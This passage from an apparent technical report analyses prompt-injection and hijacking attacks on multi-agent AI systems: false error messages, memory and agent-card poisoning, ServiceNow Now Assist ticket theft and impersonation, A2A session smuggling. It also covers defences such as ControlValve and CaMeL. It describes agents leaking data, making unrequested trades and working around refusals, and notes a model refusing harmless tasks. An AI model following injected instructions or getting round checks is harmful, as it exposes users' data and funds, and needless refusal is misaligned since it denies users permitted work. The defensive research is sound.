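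In some runs, one agent refused to take part and the system still ran the attacker's code. The orchestrator receives a refusal as another report of a failed step, and its job is to work around failed steps, which may explain this result. It can reword the request or give it to a different agent. Designers could instead have ordinary code stop the run and alert a person whenever an agent refuses for safety reasons, before the orchestrator can try again.

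Developers can also limit the damage by running code in a container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. But Triedman and colleagues found that an attacker could still steal sensitive data from inside the container. The code agent usually needs some of the user's files, so those files may be exposed even if the rest of the computer is protected.

### Other routes to the same fault

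In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes demonstrations it built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The first reproduces the attack with a web agent and a code agent, and the others use different entry points.

| Route | What happens | Suggested change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The web agent reads a malicious page and passes its code to the code agent | Record where each request came from and block invalid hand-offs |
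| Tool | A tool with a reassuring name adds instructions to the web agent's output | Allow only approved tools and isolate their data |
| Memory | One page plants a false user preference, which a later page exploits | Let agents store only predefined values, such as "Celsius" |
| Private records | The web agent copies medical records into unfinished code from a page, and the code agent runs it and sends the records out | Remove the ability to send data out while the system handles untrusted text |
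| Loop between agents | The code agent creates a page that misleads the web agent, which then calls the code agent again | Avoid loops or control them deliberately |
| Web address | The instructions are in the part of the address after the # sign | Check material from every source, not only web pages |

In the memory attack, the damage can occur days after the system receives the instruction that causes it. A user might visit the first page on Monday and see nothing wrong, then lose control of the system on Thursday after visiting a different page. An investigator who examined only Thursday's page would not find the instruction that caused the damage.

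In the last demonstration, the web agent used a language model to check the pages it visited for malicious content. The attack got past this check because the instructions were in an address the user had pasted in, and the designers had assumed that danger came only from the web. Trail of Bits concluded that security checks belong in the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents, because every hand-off goes through it. The checks should also run as fixed steps, since an attacker can manipulate an agent into reporting that a check has succeeded.

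These demonstrations used small systems built to be attacked, so they show which attack routes are possible but not how often each would work against a real product. The advice on memory and loops is still well founded, because it depends on what the systems permit and not on how often attacks succeed against a particular model.

An attacker may not need an orchestrator. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack on a version of AutoGen in which agents broadcast their messages. A malicious third-party search agent had no access to the door lock, so it asked the smart-lock agent to open the front door. An attacker could also put the request in a search result and have a benign search agent pass it on. The researchers demonstrated similar attacks on standard AutoGen and on a variant of MetaGPT in which agents communicate as equals. The lock agent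 had no rule about which agents could give it orders, as in the anarchic structures that Wooldridge and Jennings warned against.

### Newer models and the single-agent comparison

An attack on a team of agents might have worked equally well on a single agent. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems with and without the interaction between agents before attributing the attack's success to it. Malla and Siby made this comparison with CrewAI in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026). They gave the same tasks, tools and browser to one agent and to a crew of seven, which included specialists in shopping, research and files. They used two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and two of OpenAI's GPT-5.

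One of their attacks closely resembles the false "access denied" message. A shopping agent gets an error at the checkout and asks a research agent for help. The research agent finds a forum post, planted by the attacker, with advice to save the current session data and upload it to a "validation" site. That data can let someone else act as the logged-in user. The research agent passes the job to the file agent, which saves the data and reports back. When the file agent is later asked to upload the file, the request no longer indicates that the file contains secrets.

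| Model | Leaks with one agent | Leaks with a crew | Runs with a warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 10% |

Each leak rate covers 36 runs, and the last column combines both designs. The crew leaked more often with three of the four models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference is far too large to be due to chance. With GPT-5.2 the crew leaked less often, but probably not because it was more careful. When crews using the GPT models failed to carry out the attack, it was mostly because an agent wrongly concluded that the team lacked a necessary tool, so fixing that bug might make the crew less secure.

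Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the data in 32% of all its runs and warned the user in 94%. These figures add up to 126%, so it must have done both in at least a quarter of the runs. A warning after the upload helps the user to change a password but does not stop the theft. Triedman and colleagues saw similar behaviour in refusals where one part of the system identified the danger and the rest continued.

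The test also favored the attacker. The user told the agents to look online for fixes to any problem and apply them, so following a forum post was within their instructions. An agent asked only for a summary would have much less reason to follow a stranger's advice, so the leak rates might be lower.

In a second attack, a fake login page led the crew to submit the user's saved password. Most models failed this test both alone and in a crew. The exception was GPT-5.4, which leaked the full login details in 11% of runs as a single agent and 69% as a crew. The crew sensibly had a separate agent to manage passwords, but that agent relied on the shopping agent to tell it which password the page needed. The designers could instead use ordinary code that releases a password only to the site the user saved it for, so that the shopping agent's mistake would have no effect.

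The third attack works only against multi-agent systems. Two malicious sites caused two agents to hand work back to each other until CrewAI crashed. CrewAI treats each delegation as a tool call that needs an answer, and the circular request left one call unanswered. Overall, the attack worked in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixing this fault does not require a better model, because the framework could refuse to hand a task back to an agent that is still waiting for a reply.

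Malla and Siby also tried adding security instructions to the agents' prompts. In the looping attack, these instructions cut the success rate from 100% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2. CrewAI's reasoning mode, in which an agent plans its steps before acting, did not reliably help either. In the forum attack, turning it on raised the GPT-5.2 crew's leak rate from 33% to 75%. Both leak rates come from 12 runs each, so the size of the increase is uncertain. In some runs, the agent was treating the attacker's task as a genuine requirement, and the plan reinforced this.

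*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. An orchestrator hands tasks such as sending payments or booking hotels to specialist agents, and the researchers plant instructions in what those agents read. Attacks reached their goal in 36.1% of trials with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5, in 949 trials per model.

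These figures suggest that newer models resist known attacks much better, but they don't show that the design is safe. The benchmark uses prepared attacks, and a real attacker can study a system and adapt. Claude Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in the benchmark, so its low rate may partly reflect general caution. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so its rate of only 2.1% is perhaps because it was too unreliable to carry out the attacks.

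People who could adapt their attacks still found weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The participants could see the agents' whole conversations, which most real attackers cannot. But the competition did not specifically test teams of agents, so it may have missed attacks that depend on one agent trusting another.

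Even a very low leak rate can matter when many people use the same system. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied an orchestrator whose database agent could leak private records to an outsider despite access controls. They calculated that if one request in 500 caused a leak, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. This assumes roughly one relevant request per person each day. If the requests were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 500 requests would be about 63%.

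### Asking a model whether each step serves the user's goal

One defence is to add another language model as a checker. In April 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools for agents. The Hacker News' *Meta launches LlamaFirewall framework* (2025) says that one of them, Agent Alignment Checks, inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. In a multi-agent system, such a checker can read a message between two agents and judge whether the proposed step serves the user's request. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents the system as a final layer of defence, needed partly because no solution could guarantee safety.

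*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that hijacking attacks could evade these checks even when advanced models performed them.

They argue that the problem is difficult because safety conflicts with usefulness. Developers use an orchestrator because it can find another way when a step fails, and a hijacker exploits this by offering it one. In the "access denied" case, running a program to unlock the file would help produce the summary if the error were genuine. A checker that tests only whether a step serves the goal may well approve it. A stricter checker could reject every unexpected step, but it would also block legitimate attempts to recover from errors.

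Jha and colleagues give two further reasons why the conflict is hard to resolve. A step "aligned" with the user's goal has no firm definition, and the checker sees only part of what has happened. For example, it might see the orchestrator's request to run a program but not that the program came from the document. Showing it the whole run would provide the missing context but also expose it to more of the attacker's text.

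Despite this argument, a checker may still stop an attack unrelated to the user's request, such as an attempt to send out passwords during a restaurant search. But comparing a step with the request reveals less as the request gets broader. A goal such as "fix whatever is stopping this program from working" could justify almost any action.

It is better to ask who requested the step. If the system reliably records where each request came from, ordinary code can check this without judging the attacker's explanation.

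### Fixing the permitted sequence of calls

Jha and colleagues' own defence, ControlValve, generates a graph of the permitted sequences of calls between agents before each task runs, along with rules for when each call is allowed. The system must comply with both during the run. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, which confines ordinary programs to paths a security policy allows. ControlValve also applies least privilege, because agents the task does not need cannot be called.

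For the summary, the permitted sequence might run from the orchestrator to the file agent, back to the orchestrator and then to the user. The false error message could still convince both agents that someone needs to run a program. But when the orchestrator tried to call the code agent, the software would block the call because the graph contains no such step.

The protection is weaker when a task needs the dangerous agent. If a user asks for an analysis of a spreadsheet, the graph has to let the code agent run after the file agent. The rule for that call then has to distinguish code that analyses the spreadsheet from code that the spreadsheet supplied. The protection therefore depends more on the rules, which a language model writes and may make too loose or too strict. A graph made before the run also cannot cover every genuine problem. If the file really is locked, the system may have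 to give up or ask the user, even though the code agent could have opened it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this trade-off using a related defence called CaMeL, which other researchers had designed for single agents. CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but cannot call tools. Software runs the program, stores the untrusted material in variables and never passes their contents to the planning model.

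Peters-Gill and colleagues first used CaMeL to protect each of three GPT-5.2 agents separately. The user asked the team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the company's database to email the information to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to its program, which leaked the data. The researchers call this fault boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

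They also proved that the problem is general in hierarchies where agents call other agents as tools. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent has a subordinate, some user request will lead it to read the text and include it in an instruction to the subordinate. If it has a superior instead, the superior can receive the text and include it in a second instruction to the same agent. In both cases, untrusted text influences an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can use any of their tools and pass the result to another, and it shows only that at least one vulnerable request exists.

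Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model can read only the instructions, and the software rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the attached text to Julie. The hidden instruction would remain in the attached text, which the planning model could not read.

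On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate for five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks in 4,745 trials, which alone is modest evidence for the change. But all of those attacks depended on boundary laundering, which the new message format is designed to prevent, and this is stronger evidence.

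Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by much more than the difference between the two versions suggests. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL into each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Models that plan better therefore lose less, but a company may still find a combined loss of about 14 points too high for everyday work.

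Most of the lost tasks failed because an agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data, and the data then showed that another step was needed. Fixed plans also caused a less obvious error. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones. The parent agent's program, written before the answer arrived, used the wrong data without checking. A flexible orchestrator might have noticed the mismatch, so designers who fix the plan should add a check that the answer matches the request.

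Even under a perfectly enforced plan, an attacker can use false data to influence which branch of the program the agents follow. In the office assistant, the planned program might pay an invoice if it matches a purchase order and otherwise ask an employee. A forged invoice with the right order number and amount would trigger the payment. The attacker would get paid without adding a step to the program, unless it also compared the invoice's bank account with the one on file.

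Multi-CaMeL's current software can also occasionally label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior. It does not cover agents that share a memory or delegate to one another as equals, as the specialists in Malla and Siby's crew did.

Designers therefore must decide which tasks need flexibility. Paying invoices follows much the same steps every time, so the office assistant could use a fixed sequence and ask an employee about exceptions. Researching a new supplier is harder to plan, so the designers could let the orchestrator choose its own steps among agents that only read public web pages, and leave the payment agent out of the graph. A false error message could still cause unnecessary work or distort the findings, but it could not start a payment.

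## ServiceNow Now Assist: agents grouped and discoverable by default

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run help desks, personnel departments and other internal services. Its AI features, called Now Assist, let agents look for other agents to help them during a task, and automatically made newly published agents available to them. ControlValve, by contrast, fixes the list of agents that a task can call before the task begins. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, described how an ordinary employee could exploit Now Assist's design to read a help-desk ticket that the access rules kept from them. ServiceNow has since made Now Assist part of a product called ServiceNow Otto.

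### How agents find one another

Employees reach the agents through channels such as Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Two components behind the chatbot coordinate the agents. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks, and the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent when the engine needs one. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not realise that either component exists.

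ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents the arrangement as a strength because an agent that runs into difficulty can request help from the Orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues had used false error messages to exploit the same tendency to work around obstacles.

For one agent to recruit another, three conditions had to hold, and Now Assist met all of them by default:

- The language model had to support discovery. Both of the models that AppOmni lists as options did.
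- The agents had to belong to the same team. Now Assist automatically grouped all the agents that a customer published to the same channel.
- The agents had to be "discoverable". Now Assist gave every agent this status on publication.

ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in August 2025, explains that a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user says. An administrator who read this would expect people to find the agent, but might not realize that other agents can find it too.

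Automatic grouping also creates connections between agents that nobody has considered. ServiceNow describes 8 to 10 agents as ideal for one workflow. If any agent in a team of ten can recruit any other, publishing an eleventh agent adds ten new connections. FIPA's directory was similarly open, but it could expose agents to other companies, while Now Assist searches only within one team.

### The two-ticket test

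AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. The first read and summarised help-desk tickets. The second, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also set up a low-privileged account that could create tickets but not read other people's.

From that account, Costello created a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the description of a second, restricted ticket into the first before continuing with its own task. If the agent could not do this alone, the instruction allowed it to look for other agents that could. Costello then used the administrator's account to set the first agent to work on the first ticket.

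| Step | What happens | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee creates a ticket containing the instruction | The employee's right to create tickets |
| 2 | The administrator asks the ticket-reading agent to process it | The administrator's right to use the agent |
| 3 | The agent reads the instruction and seeks help | The administrator's |
| 4 | The Orchestrator finds the Record Management agent | The administrator's; the two agents are discoverable and in one team |
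| 5 | The Record Management agent reads the restricted ticket | The administrator's right to read it |
| 6 | The Record Management agent copies the contents into the employee's ticket | The administrator's right to change tickets |
| 7 | The employee opens the ticket and reads the contents | The employee's right to read their own tickets |

The attack works without the employee gaining a new permission or the administrator doing anything unusual. The Record Management agent is a confused deputy, but unlike Hardy's compiler, it has no authority of its own. It runs with the permissions of whoever started the job, so the same ticket does more damage when an administrator processes it than when a junior help-desk worker does.

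In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. On a system that could send email, agents also sent the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni does not report how many attempts these attacks took, so the tests show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

### Why the access lists and the filter did not stop it

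The access list on the restricted ticket worked as intended. It blocked the employee but allowed the Record Management agent access because the agent was acting as the administrator.

Agents can have access lists too. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that these lists control who can start an agent, but not what it can do afterwards. They would not have helped here because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

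By default, an agent has the permissions of the user who started it. This is a sensible defence against dishonest users, because an employee who asks an agent directly for a restricted ticket gets only an employee's access. It does not protect an honest user whose agent reads text written by a dishonest person. Customers can instead run an agent under a fixed account. This would limit the damage if the account had few permissions, but one use ServiceNow suggests is giving an agent more permissions than the user has.

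Now Assist also has a prompt injection filter, which AppOmni left on throughout its tests. The filter is a language model trained to recognise techniques such as persuasion and commands to ignore other instructions. Costello's ticket instead presented the copying as a condition for completing the task, a framing that may be harder to recognise. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* acknowledges that the filter may miss some attempts.

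But the filter may have detected the instruction and let it through. The July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a filter that detected and logged attacks, with blocking as an option. AppOmni does not say whether it had turned blocking on, so its test cannot show how well the filter detected attacks.

### When an unsafe default is a design fault

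ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior," but found the discovery alarming because default settings produced the behaviour. AppOmni described the problem as insecure configuration.

Both readings leave the repair to the customer. This lets ServiceNow keep a feature that helps agents finish jobs they could not finish alone. AppOmni sells a product, AgentGuard, that alerts customers to risky settings and suspicious agent behaviour, so it benefits if customers think they must keep watching for the problem. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so there is little reason to doubt AppOmni's test. But AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason for caution about Costello's warning that organisations not closely examining their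 settings are "likely already at risk", since AppOmni does not say how many customers have the dangerous combination. *AI Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow's product, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident and records no third-party testing of the agents.

Now Assist shows a weakness in testing for design faults with every setting as the manual recommends. A company can make its own design fault count as the customer's configuration error by adding a warning to the manual, without changing the product.

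The automatic grouping is a design fault because ServiceNow's designers, not the customer, made the dangerous choice to connect the agents. A customer who publishes two agents for unrelated jobs has not chosen to connect them and may not know that they are connected. The customer would be making that choice if they read about the risk and still put both agents in one team. The designers could have avoided the fault by asking the customer, when publishing each agent, which other agents could call it.

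The defaults alone may not have been enough for the theft. AppOmni states that these attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without asking the user to approve each action. Its account does not make clear whether the tools in the two-ticket test ran that way by default or Costello changed them. If Costello changed them, the defaults let one agent recruit another, but a customer would also have had to make the mistake of letting the tools run without approval before anyone could steal a ticket.

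### What each remedy would change

AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which the user must approve each action, for any tool that can read, change or delete records or send email. In the two-ticket test, the administrator would have received a request to copy one ticket into another, which the job did not require. An attentive administrator would probably refuse, but one who approves dozens of routine requests a day might not notice. Supervision also uses up much of the time that agents save. Customers can override supervised mode with a single setting, which ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists as off by default.

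Separate teams would have prevented the recruitment, because the Orchestrator searches only within a team. AppOmni advises giving each team only the agents that one kind of task needs, but concedes that an attacker could still misuse those agents' capabilities. A team that needs both a ticket reader and a powerful record editor would remain exposed, as would a single agent with the tools to read the restricted ticket and copy it.

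Giving each agent narrower duties would deal with both cases. To categorise a ticket, an agent only needs to read the ticket and choose from a fixed list of categories. If its tools could do nothing else, the instruction in the employee's ticket could at worst put the ticket in the wrong category. The Record Management agent was dangerous because it could work on many kinds of record. Several narrow agents could replace it, though the customer would have to build and maintain more agents.

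ServiceNow offers a coarser way to narrow an agent's powers, called role masking. A role is a bundle of permissions, and an administrator can list the roles that an agent may use. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* defines the result as the overlap between that list and the roles of the person who started the agent:

agent's roles = user's roles ∩ approved roles

If a user with the administrator and help desk roles starts an agent whose approved roles are help desk and personnel, the agent runs with only the help desk role. It could no longer make anyone an administrator, but it could still copy one ticket into the other if help desk staff can read and edit both.

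AppOmni also advises monitoring agents and comparing the tools they use with their original task. This could catch the theft, since summarising a ticket should not involve opening a different one. ServiceNow's automatic alarm for runaway agents would not catch it, because the alarm reacts only when at least 25 records have each triggered an agent several times, and by default it only warns.

Another fix would be to check where information goes. Before an agent writes to a ticket, ordinary code could check whether everyone who can read that ticket can also read everything the agent has opened during the job. In the two-ticket test, the employee could read the first ticket but not the second, so the code would block the copy regardless of which agent made it or why. This would sometimes block useful work, such as telling an employee about a solution the agent found in a restricted ticket.

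### The impersonation flaw that ServiceNow patched

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a separate flaw in ServiceNow's agents that let someone without an account impersonate any user. *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, confirms the flaw and the affected products.

Companies can connect Virtual Agent to outside services such as Slack. ServiceNow had added connections that let other companies' agents reach its own, and two decisions made them unsafe. Every customer's system authenticated these connections with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could connect to any customer that had them active. The system then identified the person only by an email address, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity.

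At first, Costello could use this to do little more than send help-desk staff messages in someone else's name. Costello then found an internal workflow that could start any active agent, even one the customer had not published to a channel. The Record Management agent from the two-ticket test was present in every system, under the same identifier. Posing as an administrator, Costello had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role.

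Two of the remedies for the two-ticket test would have failed here. Separate teams would have made no difference, because Costello called the powerful agent directly. The agent's tool was in supervised mode and asked for approval, but the reliability of human approval depends on checking who gives it, and Costello was impersonating the person entitled to approve. The request went to an address Costello could not see, so the researcher waited a few seconds and sent an approval.

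Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the Record Management agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company updated most of the systems it hosts and supplied patches to customers who run their own, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

ServiceNow repaired the impersonation flaw within a week but left agent discovery as designed. Both resulted from design decisions, so the different responses cannot be explained by treating the impersonation flaw as a coding error. ServiceNow chose to use a shared secret and rely on email addresses, which AppOmni assumes it did for users' convenience. GCVE, another public vulnerability database, classes the impersonation flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the two-ticket test equally well.

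A likelier reason is that ServiceNow could remove the flaw that let a stranger act as a customer's administrator without taking away anything useful. Agent discovery is harder to remove because customers want their agents to help one another, and some may have come to depend on it.

Removing the Record Management agent also removed the powerful agent used in the two-ticket test. But AppOmni describes the repairs as "point-in-time fixes" because customers can build equally powerful agents.

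### Later changes to the defaults

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that ServiceNow would make no changes to agent discovery beyond clearer documentation. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes*, however, successive releases have changed the protections around discovery, adding access lists for agents and then role masking.

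| Protection | Earlier position | Later position | Likely effect on the two-ticket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists for agents | Agents without a list were open by default | New systems refuse access by default; upgraded systems have to opt in | None, because the administrator may use both agents |
| Role masking | Agents inherited all of the user's roles | Customers can limit the roles | Would stop the granting of administrator rights, but perhaps not the copying |
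| Prompt-injection filter | Logged attacks, with blocking optional | Blocks and logs by default for most AI features | Would stop the attack if the filter recognised the instruction |

ServiceNow's documentation is inconsistent about the last change. In March 2026, its *Configure prompt injection attack protection* listed blocking as the default, except for features that belong to the underlying platform or that customers build themselves. The company's overview of the filter, updated the same day, still listed logging as the default and advised customers to study the logs before turning on blocking. An administrator would have to check the setting to know which applies.

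Developers who define agents in code now have to make more of these choices themselves. Under ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, they must specify who can start each agent and, unless it runs under a fixed account, which roles it can use. Workflows that combine several agents run in supervised mode by default, and the developer has to name the members of the team. This nearly repairs the original fault, because agents can't be added to a workflow's team by accident. But an agent outside a workflow is still available by default through both the Now Assist panel and Virtual Agent. Two developers who accept that default will publish their agents to the same channels, and AppOmni found that agents sharing a channel were grouped automatically.

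## The Agent2Agent protocol: trusting what another agent says

Now Assist looks for help only among one customer's agents, but the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent find other organisations' agents and give them tasks. The agent may therefore deal with one whose owner is dishonest. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) says the company announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

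The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports growing use of the protocol inside companies. Few agents are open to the public, however. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 valid agent cards, the files used to advertise agents. Their probe could not detect agents inside private company networks.

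### How one agent hires another

Suppose the office assistant needs a credit check on a new supplier, and a credit agency offers an agent for this. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the assistant is the client and the agency's agent is the remote agent. The job could go through these steps:

1. The agency publishes an agent card with the agent's name, description, skills, network address and login methods.
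2. The assistant gets the card from a standard location on the agency's website, from a registry, or from its own settings.
3. The assistant sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed".
4. If the remote agent needs more information, it changes the status to "input required" and asks a question. The assistant replies under the same identifier.
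5. The remote agent returns the credit report as an "artifact", which the specification keeps separate from the conversation.

Another identifier can group several tasks into one session. The remote agent may keep what the client sent earlier in the session and use it in later tasks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data sources rather than to other agents. An agent can use both protocols, receiving a task through A2A and calling the tools it needs through MCP.

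| Security measure | Status in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypting connections | Required in production |
| Remote agent checks each request's credentials | Required, by whatever methods its card declares |
| Client checks the remote server's certificate | Recommended |
| Provider signs the card | Optional |
| Client verifies a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Remote agent recognises repeated messages | Optional |

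This is more than FIPA required, but an agent can still declare no login method. Most of the mandatory checks protect the remote agent from its clients, so a client has less protection from a malicious remote agent.

### A description that the model reads as an instruction

A client usually chooses a remote agent by having a language model read the available cards. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a host agent builds a prompt from a booking request, its own instructions, its list of tools and every card it has stored. The model decides which agent should do the job and in what steps. One card's description contains an attacker's instructions. The host copies the card into the prompt word for word, so the model treats the attacker's text as part of its planning instructions.

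The attack works before the client contacts the attacker's agent. Since the host includes every stored card, a malicious card could also affect tasks unrelated to the agent it describes. The attacker needs only a web domain to publish the card on and a client that reads it.

The designers could remove this fault by never showing the card's text to the planning model. An administrator would review each remote agent and write a short description for the model to use instead. The company would then lose part of A2A's appeal, the ability to send tasks to unfamiliar agents automatically.

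The administrator would also have to review changes, because a provider can replace a harmless card with a malicious one after the client trusts it. The specification also lets a remote agent send clients a more detailed card once they have logged in, and this card can differ between clients. A company that reviewed only the public card could therefore receive a description its administrator has never seen.

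### A card that wins every task

A card can also mislead without giving any instructions. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, calls an agent's skills "largely a descriptive concept". Nothing in the format proves that an agent can do what its card advertises. If several agents offer credit checks and one is advertised as the fastest and most accurate, a model that compares only the descriptions may choose it every time. That agent's owner would then receive the details of every supplier the assistant wanted to check. FIPA's directory had the same weakness, but when a language model makes the choice, the wording of the advertisement also matters.

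Two annotators read all 310 public cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, with a claimed accuracy of 94.7%, and included the sentence "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The card may just be aggressive marketing aimed at machines. The annotators judged only the cards' text, so their labels do not show whether any of the agents behaved dishonestly.

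Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen cards. They altered each of 60 benign cards in ten ways, producing 600 malicious or suspicious versions. The alterations included hidden commands, exaggerated claims, skills unrelated to the agent's purpose and disguised web addresses. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, detected only 33.7%.

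Several models were worse at detecting exaggerated claims meant to manipulate the ranking than at detecting injected instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 detected every card with an injected instruction but only 75% of the cards with manipulative claims. An exaggerated claim can look like ordinary advertising, and a checker that rejected all advertising would reject many honest agents.

The models also did less well on the real cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. The study measured only whether models noticed the manipulation, not whether the cards would have changed an orchestrator's choice.

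A better way to judge an agent's ability is to use evidence that its owner did not write. The company could test several credit agents on suppliers whose records it already knows, then have ordinary code choose among those that passed. An agent could still behave well during the test and badly later, but its description would no longer affect whether it was chosen.

### Extra requests in an open session

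In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which takes place after the client has chosen an agent and the session has begun. After receiving a legitimate request, a malicious remote agent sends extra requests of its own before returning the expected answer. The user normally sees only that answer.

A2A lets a remote agent ask questions in the middle of a task because it may need more information to continue. In the specification's example, a travel agent has to ask where a customer wants to fly. But the client's model may not distinguish between a question that helps with the task and one that serves the remote agent's owner. The remote agent can also adapt its next request to the client's last reply, which a malicious document cannot do.

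Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a finance assistant as the client and a research assistant as the malicious remote agent. In one, the user asked the finance assistant for an investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on the AI market. The finance assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the finance assistant gradually revealed the conversation history, its system instructions and the details of its tools. The research assistant then delivered the briefing.

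In the other demonstration, the research assistant already had information about the finance assistant's tool for buying shares. It presented extra steps as requirements for processing the news request. The finance assistant followed them and bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The finance assistant was a confused deputy because it used its authority to trade on behalf of the research assistant, which had none.

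When a client delegates a task, it normally gives the remote agent instructions. Here instructions also went from the remote agent to the client, because the client's model treated the remote agent's requests as part of the task.

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen anyone use it in the wild. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in drawing attention to such attacks because it sells products intended to block them.

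### Protocol, framework or application?

Unit 42 says it found no vulnerability in A2A itself, and that the same trust between agents would endanger any protocol that stores conversation history. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* likewise attributes the main risks to how developers implement and use A2A.

For session smuggling, this is mostly right. A question about a departure city and a question about a customer's portfolio can have the same format, and the protocol has no way to determine which one the task requires. The main design fault was in the application. Its designers gave an agent that talks to outsiders a tool for buying shares and let it use the tool without the customer's approval, so the purchase could happen without any coding error.

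Frameworks share some responsibility because of their defaults. In AG2, for example, developers have to turn on both card signing and signature verification, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A framework could also disable sensitive tools by default whenever an agent handles a message from another organisation.

The protocol's design is more to blame for malicious cards. Its designers had agents describe themselves in free text, although they expected language models to read it, and they made signatures optional. The specification's registration details for its message format require software to "sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks", but the specification gives no method for doing this.

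### Altered messages between honest agents

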